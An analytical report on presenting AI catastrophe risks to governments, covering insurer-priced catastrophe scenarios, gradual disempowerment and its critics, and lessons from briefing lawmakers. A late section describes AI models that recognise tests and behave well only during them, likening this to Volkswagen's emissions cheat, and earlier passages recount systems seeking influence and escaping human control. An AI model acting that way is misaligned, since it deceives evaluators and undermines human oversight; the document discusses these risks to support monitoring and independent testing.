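
A limit for each model works better for event risks than for diffuse ones. If each model may add at most 0.5% to the chance of some gradual harm, and 20 models each add 0.1%, every model passes, although together they add about 2%. A regulator would also need a limit for the whole industry and a way to divide it up.

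Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose giving the stories and the numbers to different people:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also follow real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into one figure for the known risk.
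5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes a new story, and the process repeats.

A useful scenario contains at least one point where somebody could have stopped the disaster. In one example, a terrorist asks an AI system for a poison that is cheap to make from available materials, produces it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then use. A government could require AI companies to report such requests, and could then monitor the laboratories. This gives officials specific measures to fund even if they distrust the estimated probability of the attack.

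The paper's main formal result concerns an analyst who skips the exercise. For each imagined risk k, λₖ is the underwriters' estimate of how often it happens, ξₖ is the average loss, and πₖ is the share of the risk that the analyst would have noticed anyway. Compared with the underwriters' total, the analyst's estimate is off by

Σ (πₖ − 1) λₖ ξₖ.

Since π is less than 1, the result is negative, so the analyst's estimate is too low. In an example with invented figures, one risk happens once in 50 years on average and costs $50 billion, and the analyst would notice 60% of it without the exercise. A second risk happens once in 100 years and costs $200 billion, and the analyst would notice only 10% of it. The underwriters expect losses of $1 billion a year from the first and $2 billion from the second. The analyst misses $0.4 billion of the first and $1.8 billion of the second, which is $2.2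 billion of the $3 billion total, or nearly three-quarters.

The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates, and the model assumes that the underwriters' mistakes about losses average out to zero. If the second risk really costs only $0.2 billion a year, the analyst whose estimate was a tenth of the underwriters' is right, but the formula still gives an error of $1.8 billion. The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently at a steady rate. Carpenter and colleagues accept that real attacks may come in clusters, for example after hackers discover a new weakness.

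Carpenter and colleagues claim that the exercise can also reduce excessive pessimism. Because the underwriters didn't write the story, they can decide that a terrifying disaster is very unlikely. This is plausible, since people who have spent weeks on a story may become attached to it. But the argument depends on the underwriters making smaller errors about frequency as the imagined disaster gets larger. The largest disasters also have the least data, so the errors could just as easily grow. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that anxious underwriters could exaggerate a risk enough to trigger an unnecessary ban, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance theirs.

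More detail in a story may also push up the underwriters' estimates, as it did for the forecasters in Istanbul. One version of the model leaves out this effect and assumes that detail only makes the estimates less noisy. Separating the writers from the underwriters doesn't prevent the upward push, but the agency could test for it by giving some underwriters the full story and others a one-line version, and comparing their answers.

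The exercise also leaves out diffuse risks on purpose. The model divides losses into sudden jumps and slow changes, and the underwriters estimate only the jumps. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this omission, but think regulators should concentrate on surprises. They also admit that writers may choose scenarios that resemble ones they already know, but argue that even a biased selection is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios. That may be true of the total estimate but not necessarily of how a budget is divided, because ten rounds of sudden catastrophes would each raise the estimate for event risks and leave the estimate for slow risks unchanged.

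### Making insurers price a catastrophe

The American government already runs a partial version of this exercise for terrorism. Insurers stopped offering terrorism cover after the attacks of 2001, so in 2002 Congress created a programme in which the government shares the largest losses. Each year the Treasury writes a new attack scenario, and larger insurers must calculate what it would cost them. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) set a 15 May deadline.

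*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes the latest scenario. Terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malware. The insurers get the exact coordinates and assume the cloud service returns within a week.

In the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the insurers' estimated losses total about $14.6 billion. The government would pay $4.8 billion of this, then recover it through a charge on commercial policies. The attack on the cloud provider accounts for nearly 90% of the loss. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, would have cost insurers about $1.5 billion.

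Projected losses rose almost tenfold in a year because officials wrote a different scenario, though the danger of terrorism may not have changed. The insurers estimate losses but not probabilities, so their estimates can't show which attack deserves more attention. If an attack like the one in Newark had a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year and one like the Virginia attack had a 1 in 500 chance, each would have an expected loss of about $30 million a year.

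Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They point out that insurers already have staff and software to estimate losses, which war games usually lack. The government can also compel insurers to take part. More than 700 companies were expected to respond to the terrorism exercise in 2017, while 57 firms took part in scenario exercises at the insurance market Lloyd's of London in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, although that presumably doesn't include the insurers' own time.

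*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes a related proposal, that the terrorism programme, Lloyd's and the UK's insurance regulator should commission AI catastrophe scenarios. Its main concern is that a single fault could hit many customers at once, because more than 80% of business deployments depend on three AI providers. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from better data, but a shared fault is a kind of loss that one insurer can't see from its own records.

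The terrorism programme may not transfer easily. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out in a comment to the Treasury that the programme was designed to bring back cover that insurers had withdrawn. Cyber insurers still sell policies, but losses could pile up across all of them at once. FDD also doubts that most cyber incidents would count as terrorism, and an accident involving an AI agent would fit the definition even less well. These are stronger objections to copying the government's promise to share losses than to copying the yearly exercise.

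A bigger concern is who picks the scenario. The office that writes it decides what hundreds of companies will spend weeks calculating, and in an AI version it would have similar influence over which dangers seem real. Insurers also count only the losses they insure. The terrorism exercise has left out liability claims in every year except 2020 because they are hard to project, and nobody has insurance against a gradual loss of political influence. An exercise run through insurers will produce large, official-looking figures for event risks and none for many diffuse ones.

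The government could limit this by drawing each year's scenario at random from a published list of scenarios that differ in cause, speed and number of actors. For slow harms, it could ask other people, for example by having tax officials estimate what would happen to public revenue if workers' share of national income fell by a quarter.

### Evidence of changed decisions

There is little evidence that any of these methods has changed an institution's spending. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that the terrorism programme strengthened the private insurance market. But the programme also requires insurers to offer cover and commits the government to sharing their losses, and either could explain the improvement even if the scenarios had no effect. The programme expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. If legislators use the Virginia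 figures to change its terms, that would be a clear case of a priced scenario affecting public money.

Ten years after the Pentagon announced capability-based planning, Danzig found that it was still choosing major equipment by predicting the future. In 2019, *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, by Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, was still recommending methods related to robust decision making to an Air Force planning office. Singapore's government has gone further and built a permanent scenario-planning system with its own research centre. This shows that a state can keep such work going, but not that it spends better as a result. British officials are still considering whether to assess several scenarios for each risk.

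Some critics object more fundamentally that an invented probability can mislead people more than having none. Officials who see "5%" in a budget paper may not know that it averages one expert's estimate of 0.1% and another's of 9.9%. Underwriters are good at estimating car accidents partly because they can keep checking their estimates against claims, but nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened. People may also stop discussing a risk too soon once they have a precise figure.

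A budget implies a judgment about likelihood even when planners leave out the probabilities. Planners who weight every scenario equally, as Mengesha and colleagues did, are treating them as equally important. Writing down the probabilities at least lets other people dispute them.

Much of the harm comes from reducing a wide disagreement to one number. In the regret example, the choice between emergency response and public institutions depended on whether the gradual future had more than a 29% chance. If experts' estimates ranged from 2% to 15%, their disagreement wouldn't affect the decision. If they ranged from 10% to 50%, it would, and the planners would have good reason to fund research on how likely the gradual future is, or to split the money until they knew more.

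## Presenting gradual or unfamiliar AI risks to institutions

Before a government pays for research into how likely a gradual harm is, somebody has to explain the harm to a busy official. Gradual disempowerment is a good test case because people who warn about it think it could end in human extinction, yet much of it would look like progress.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why companies and governments give people as much of what they want as they do. Part of the reason is that people can vote and choose what to buy, but institutions also need them. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so companies can profit by producing what workers want. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that depends on taxes from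 skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and even a dictator has to worry that the police might refuse orders.

AI could make companies and governments less dependent on people in several ways at once. If AI does most of the work, less money reaches households as wages, and companies have less reason to sell to them. If taxes come mainly from AI profits, a government loses little by neglecting its citizens' education. If machines do the policing, no human officer can refuse an order. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human managers may lose business to a faster rival, and governments face similar pressure from other countries.

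The closest historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil. Governments that hardly need to tax their citizens tend to be less answerable to them. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions may survive if they are strong before the new revenue arrives. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI could also change the institutions themselves, by drafting laws and producing much of what people read and watch.

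In the milder of two scenarios, people grow richer but lose political influence, much as many Indigenous cultures in North America are flourishing artistically but have little influence over the states they live in. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. Wages might rise for years before they collapse, so the early evidence could look like good news.

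### Other accounts of a slow catastrophe

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar danger in a 2019 post, *What failure looks like*. In the first part, which he called going out "with a whimper", machine learning makes society much better at achieving whatever it can measure, at the expense of what people want. A school system, for example, might raise test scores without teaching children more. In the second part, which he called going out "with a bang", training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

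In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) separates "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event ends or cripples humanity, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken the systems that society depends on until they collapse under a shock they could once have absorbed. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

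| Account | What builds up | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, part one | Reliance on systems that pursue measurable targets | People can no longer steer society |
| Christiano, part two | Systems that seek influence | A sudden breakdown |
| Kasirzadeh | Weaknesses in systems that depend on one another | A shock causes a collapse |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions' independence from people | Possibly no clear final event |

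The ending of Kasirzadeh's story affects what readers will want to fund. An official who finishes it may ask for stronger power grids. These would help against the cyberattack but leave the distrust and unemployment in place, so society would still be vulnerable to a different shock. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks that run through the whole banking system.

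None of these accounts requires the change to take many decades. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. An official who hears "gradual" may assume there is much more time.

### Why the risk is hard to present

A presenter normally starts with an incident, an adversary or a responsible department, and gradual disempowerment has none of these. Each step may also be an improvement. When a tax office replaces its call centre with AI, callers wait less and the office saves money. The harm appears only when many offices have done the same and no one is left who could do the work differently.

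Responsibility is divided among institutions, which makes the overall problem easy to miss. A labour ministry sees lost jobs, a finance ministry sees changing tax receipts, and an election regulator sees turnout. Each may reasonably expect another to deal with the problem. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this division can make matters worse. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they become dependent on a government that no longer relies on them.

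Kulveit has found that listeners often deflect the argument. When they are told that people may lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute the money. If the concern is that the state may stop responding to citizens, they say democracy or culture will prevent it. Others turn to a more familiar AI risk, or to a detail such as whether machines will ever give better massages than people. Some alignment researchers say that future AI will solve the problem if it is aligned, and that humanity is doomed anyway if it isn't. Kulveit suspects that careers and funding built around other risks partly explain these responses.

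These are one person's impressions, and his co-authors don't necessarily share them. Some readers gave a simpler explanation, that the summary had seemed implausible and they had other things to read. Others wanted a full example in which every step was believable. A presenter who treats all disagreement as avoidance is likely to miss real flaws in the argument. Asking listeners which step they doubt would be more useful.

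Governments have acted on a diffuse harm before. As Chin recounts, scientists proposed in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 countries signed a treaty to phase them out. No attacker was involved, and the products were useful. But scientists could measure ozone levels, and manufacturers could switch to other chemicals. Nobody has an equivalent measure of human influence over institutions, or a substitute for AI that does the same work without affecting that influence.

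### The case for waiting

Even someone who accepts that the mechanism is possible may think other risks should come first. Davidson argues this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes after a couple of days with the paper. He argues that by the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is obvious, it may be too late to stop, whereas people have time to study a slow problem as it develops and to use better AI against it, so work on it can wait.

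Davidson also doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and if AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. If researchers had solved alignment, the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would have honest, highly capable AI advisers who would warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson guesses that total disempowerment despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

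Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial answer about capital, citing an argument that England's landed aristocrats owned most of what mattered before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Davidson also builds a stronger version of the theory than the one he criticises. In his version, hundreds of firms compete to sell AI that flatters its users, people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and those who want honest AI become a shrinking minority. He found this version more convincing than he had expected.

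Much of the dispute is about who would lose power. Davidson accepts that market competition could leave a small elite in charge without anyone seizing power. That distinction matters to a foundation that funds only existential risks, but much less to citizens, who lose influence either way. Some critics go further, arguing that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, since human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. A briefing should therefore describe the harm as people losing the ability to change decisions, not just as AI making them.

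A small calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Let p be the probability that the risk is real, L the loss if nobody acts, and c the cost of acting. Acting now would prevent a fraction f of the loss. Waiting saves the cost if the risk turns out not to be real, but if it is real, acting later prevents only a smaller fraction, g. Waiting is better when

f − g < c(1 − p) / pL.

If p is 10%, L is 1,000 and c is 10, the right-hand side is 0.09, so waiting is better as long as delay makes the remedy less than nine percentage points less effective. If c is only 1, the limit falls to 0.9 percentage points. An expensive reform can therefore be worth postponing when a cheap one is not. Davidson expects delay to make the response more effective because people will know more, and if so, waiting is always better. Kulveit and colleagues expect delay to make it less effective, because the process weakens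 voting, protest and the other ways people would respond.

Officials can respond to a problem as it emerges only if somebody is watching for it, so monitoring is a sensible first request even for a reader who agrees with Davidson.

### What policymakers think of catastrophic risk

The people who would receive such a request often need little persuading that governments are unprepared. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. They included officials from the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and campaign groups. Most thought existing arrangements were inadequate, and several expected improvement only after a disaster.

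A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because they deal with diffuse risks to whole populations rather than distinct events, and that governments treat each emergency as something nobody could have predicted. A former government researcher thought lack of time might cause short-term thinking as much as power politics does, and compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs".

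The interviewees also disliked abstraction. A leading AI policymaker said it was hard to have a meaningful conversation in "very general terms", and several interviewees moved quickly from describing a threat to discussing what they could do about it. One explained that when a health official asks for "preparedness" money, the finance ministry will press them on what the word means and what return the money will bring. A request for money to "preserve human agency" would probably face similar questions.

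Wording can directly affect funding. One person Nathan and Hyams interviewed persuaded a senior aide in Congress to change a small piece of text in a directive, and a significant sum went to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk. Another thought that the phrase "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders and preferred "tail end risk mitigation". The interviews took place in 2019 and 2020, before most officials had used a chatbot. Nathan and Hyams found participants through contacts and recommendations, so their study shows that some policymakers hold these attitudes, but not how common each one is.

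### What one campaign learned from briefing lawmakers

More recent accounts come from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) reports that 80–85% of the British parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Members of the House of Commons typically had three to five staff, most of them busy with constituents' problems. One in three lawmakers agreed to support a public statement that mentioned the risk of extinction, although the first politicians and parliamentary staff to see it had predicted that nobody would.

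García Martínez usually began by listing the scientists and company heads who had signed a 2023 warning about extinction from AI, because lawmakers had no reason to trust a stranger's claims. She then explained how developers make AI. She looked for explanations that a politician could repeat to constituents, such as that AI is "grown, not built", and found that concrete examples of worrying AI behaviour helped.

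Her later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes a parliamentarian who interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that, she brought up practical steps earlier in her conversations. Support also became easier to win once 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, because those lawmakers introduced her to colleagues.

By May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters after more than 160 meetings, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which relied on the group's own data. The evaluation puts the success rate at roughly one in two. At that rate, the meetings would account for only about 80 signatures, so many of the others may have come through colleagues. The group also drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban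 on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

ControlAI has an interest in presenting its campaign as a success, and the lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, so they were probably more receptive than average. Signing a statement is also much easier than moving money between departments. Still, these results are good evidence that politicians will publicly support action on a risk with no precedent. They are weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, because the briefings described a superintelligent system escaping human control.

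### A one-page briefing

The page below is for a finance ministry. Its figures are illustrative, and the stories are inventions.

> The public could gradually lose control over institutions that use AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need their work, taxes and consent. As AI takes over the work, institutions lose less by ignoring people, and people find it harder to change decisions they dislike. Each step may save money or improve a service. The chance that citizens of this country lose most of their influence over major decisions by 2045, by any route of this kind, is somewhere between 1% and 50%. The range is wide because experts disagree and nobody has relevant statistics. Three examples, which are not forecasts, illustrate what could happen. In the first, a tax office replaces its staff with AI, and years later a court finds thousands of bills unlawful, but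 nobody is left who can work out the right ones. In the second, taxes on four AI companies pay for most public spending, and ministers drop policies when the companies object but not when voters do. In the third, AI does most office work, citizens own part of it through a public fund, and a newly elected government reverses an unpopular AI policy within a month. Ministers receive a report within three months if two of these four warnings appear: (1) workers' share of national income falls by five percentage points in three years; (2) the share of public revenue that comes from taxes on people's earnings and spending falls by a fifth in five years; (3) officials take more than 30 days to correct one in 20 of the AI decisions that citizens successfully challenge; (4) an essential service fails a yearly test in which it runs for a week without AI. Ministers need to decide now whether to spend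 £2 million a year for ten years on these measurements and make one named official responsible for them. The concern would prove wrong if AI came to do twice as much of the country's work as it does today and, for five years, none of the four warnings appeared and elections still led to changes in AI policy.

Researchers have tested some of the ideas behind this page, though not the page itself.

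| Part of the page | What supports it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A few plain steps | The experiment in which people judged a hard-to-picture disease less likely; García Martínez on arguments that people can repeat | One experiment and a campaigner's experience |
| One probability for the whole class | Experiments in which adding a cause made an outcome seem likelier | Strong, and partly on professional forecasters |
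| Probability before stories | Tetlock's finding that detailed scenarios inflated experts' estimates | The order is judgment alone |
| Several short stories | Evidence that stories outlast statistics in memory; the case for sets of scenarios | Moderate; the number three is judgment alone |
| Measurements | Kulveit and colleagues propose similar ones | Judgment alone |
| Thresholds | None | Judgment alone |
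| A specific decision | Nathan and Hyams on finance ministries; García Martínez on next steps | Interviews and a campaigner's experience |
| What would show it is wrong | None | Judgment alone |

The thresholds are the weakest part. Kulveit and colleagues say research is still needed to identify the tipping points beyond which people could no longer recover their influence, and Kasirzadeh leaves the threshold values for later work. The numbers given show when somebody should look more closely and should not be read as the point at which disaster follows.

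Even modest thresholds will sometimes produce false alarms, since workers' share of income can fall in an ordinary recession. Suppose each of the four warnings independently has a 10% chance of appearing for a harmless reason in a given period. There is a 34% chance that at least one appears, but only about a 5% chance that at least two do. That is why the page's trigger for a report is two warnings. The warnings are unlikely to be fully independent, because a recession would also reduce tax revenue, so the true chance of at least two would be somewhat higher.

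A probability range of 1% to 50% is precise enough to justify inexpensive measurements. Suppose the harm would cost £30 billion, about 1% of what the UK produces in a year. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is £300 million. Measurements costing £20 million over ten years would pay for themselves if their warning prevented 7% of that loss. Readers who put the probability at 50% will want to do more, but they have no reason to refuse the measurements either. The calculation assumes that somebody acts on the results, and British officials failed to act on many of the lessons from their pandemic exercises.

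The range covers every route to the outcome, including one that leaves a small elite in power. Davidson thinks that route is much more likely than the total disempowerment of humanity, so a page about total disempowerment alone would need a lower figure. Critch's 50% is for worldwide extinction and is only a rough guide to the top of the range. If an official asks, a presenter should explain where each end of the range comes from.

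The third story shows the official what success would look like. If all the examples were warnings, the official might conclude that the only remedy is to stop using AI. RAND's economic games made slow change playable by turning it into an emergency. The page doesn't need to do that, because the decision requested there makes sense before any emergency.

The final part of the page would also help if one of the theory's assumptions turned out to be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped, AI might never do twice as much work as it does today. The concern would then be untested rather than disproved, and the ministry could reasonably stop paying for the measurements.

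### A technical threat with no precedent

Some AI risks are unfamiliar but not gradual. Suppose a developer's new model can recognise when it is being tested, and behaves well during tests but differently afterwards. This threat involves a specific product, a developer and possibly a regulator, so an official knows whom to contact. Disbelief is the greater obstacle. A parliamentary staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and one parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks.

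The same one-page format works for scheming with a few changes. The description of the mechanism should rule out common misunderstandings, since García Martínez found that people often assume a system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. The system only needs a goal that it can reach more easily by misleading them. A demonstration would help much more than it could for gradual disempowerment, because a researcher can show a model scheming in a laboratory.

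A historical example can replace one of the invented stories. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The case shows that a product can pass every official test and still pollute too much on the road. The briefing should also explain how AI models differ. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, and investigators could find it in the code. Nobody writes such behaviour into an AI model, and researchers can't reliably find it by examining the model's internals.

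The probability should come in two parts. Testers can estimate how often a model misbehaves in a laboratory, but how often that misbehavior would cause serious harm outside it is a matter of judgment. A single figure would make the judgment look as reliable as the measurement.

Test results also need careful reading. If a model misbehaves in 1% of cases, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests is

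0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

so 300 clean results are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. But suppose the model recognises half the tests and behaves well on all of those. Only 150 tests then tell anyone anything, and the chance of a clean record rises to 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%. A useful indicator would therefore be the difference between a model's behaviour in tests that it recognises and in tests that it apparently doesn't. A regulator might investigate if misbehaviour is twice as common in the second group, though that threshold is again only a judgment.

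Someone presenting the risk that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test could ask for money for independent testers who keep their tests secret, and for the power to delay a release while the testers investigate. The concern would look much weaker if several generations of models behaved the same way whether or not they recognised a test, and if their behaviour in ordinary use matched the test results.

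### When a vivid example is honest

Both briefings use examples because people find them easier to understand and remember. Psychologists have found that examples can also raise readers' estimates of a risk for bad reasons. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, the researcher Wei Dai worried that a vivid story about one risk could stick in readers' minds and lead them to think that risk was the main or only one. He wanted writers to stress that it was one of many.

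Toning a story down can mislead people too. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained that Christiano's wording had hidden that AI systems would end up controlling military force. A journalist at Vox had taken "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Christiano agreed that the word gave the wrong impression, but he defended keeping robot armies in the background. He argued that people would have lost the chance to act long before the armies appeared, and that readers who pictured them would underestimate how hard the problem was.

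An example is informative when readers learn something relevant from it and it would still work if they knew why the writer had chosen it. The Volkswagen case meets both conditions, since an official who learns that the writer picked it because hidden behaviour is hard to imagine has no reason to feel tricked. A briefing on tax revenue that opened with a child dying from a nerve agent would fail, because the death would frighten readers without teaching them anything about tax.

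It is harder to judge a writer who believes readers underestimate a risk and uses a gripping story to raise their estimates. The story might make those estimates more accurate, but the writer would have to know how far off readers were and how much the story would move them, and the results of experiments on vividness vary too much to tell. Campaigners for other risks can justify their own stories the same way, and an official who receives ten such briefings learns mainly which campaigners write well. It is more honest to state the probability, say that diffuse risks are hard to picture, and offer the story as help with picturing one.

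The signatures on the 2023 statement are evidence that the risk deserves attention, particularly since some signatories run AI companies. But the statement called for making extinction risk a global priority, not for banning superintelligence. A campaigner who shows the list and then asks for a ban should explain that difference and mention that other experts disagree. García Martínez gives a practical reason to be open about this, which is that campaigners who change their message from one audience to another will lose their audiences' trust.

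The change to the congressional directive is more troubling than any vivid story. The interviewee who arranged it told Nathan and Hyams that the member of Congress didn't really care about the issue or understand it. Someone who warns that citizens are losing control of their institutions has a particular reason to make sure the elected official understands the decision, even if the money was well spent, and even though aides routinely settle details for busy politicians.

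Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water, and Fortune (2026) used the same comparison to describe how British lawmakers feel about advanced AI. The comparison explains a gradual danger in a few words, but real frogs jump out when the water gets too hot. It also implies that the victims never notice in time, and Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether that is true.
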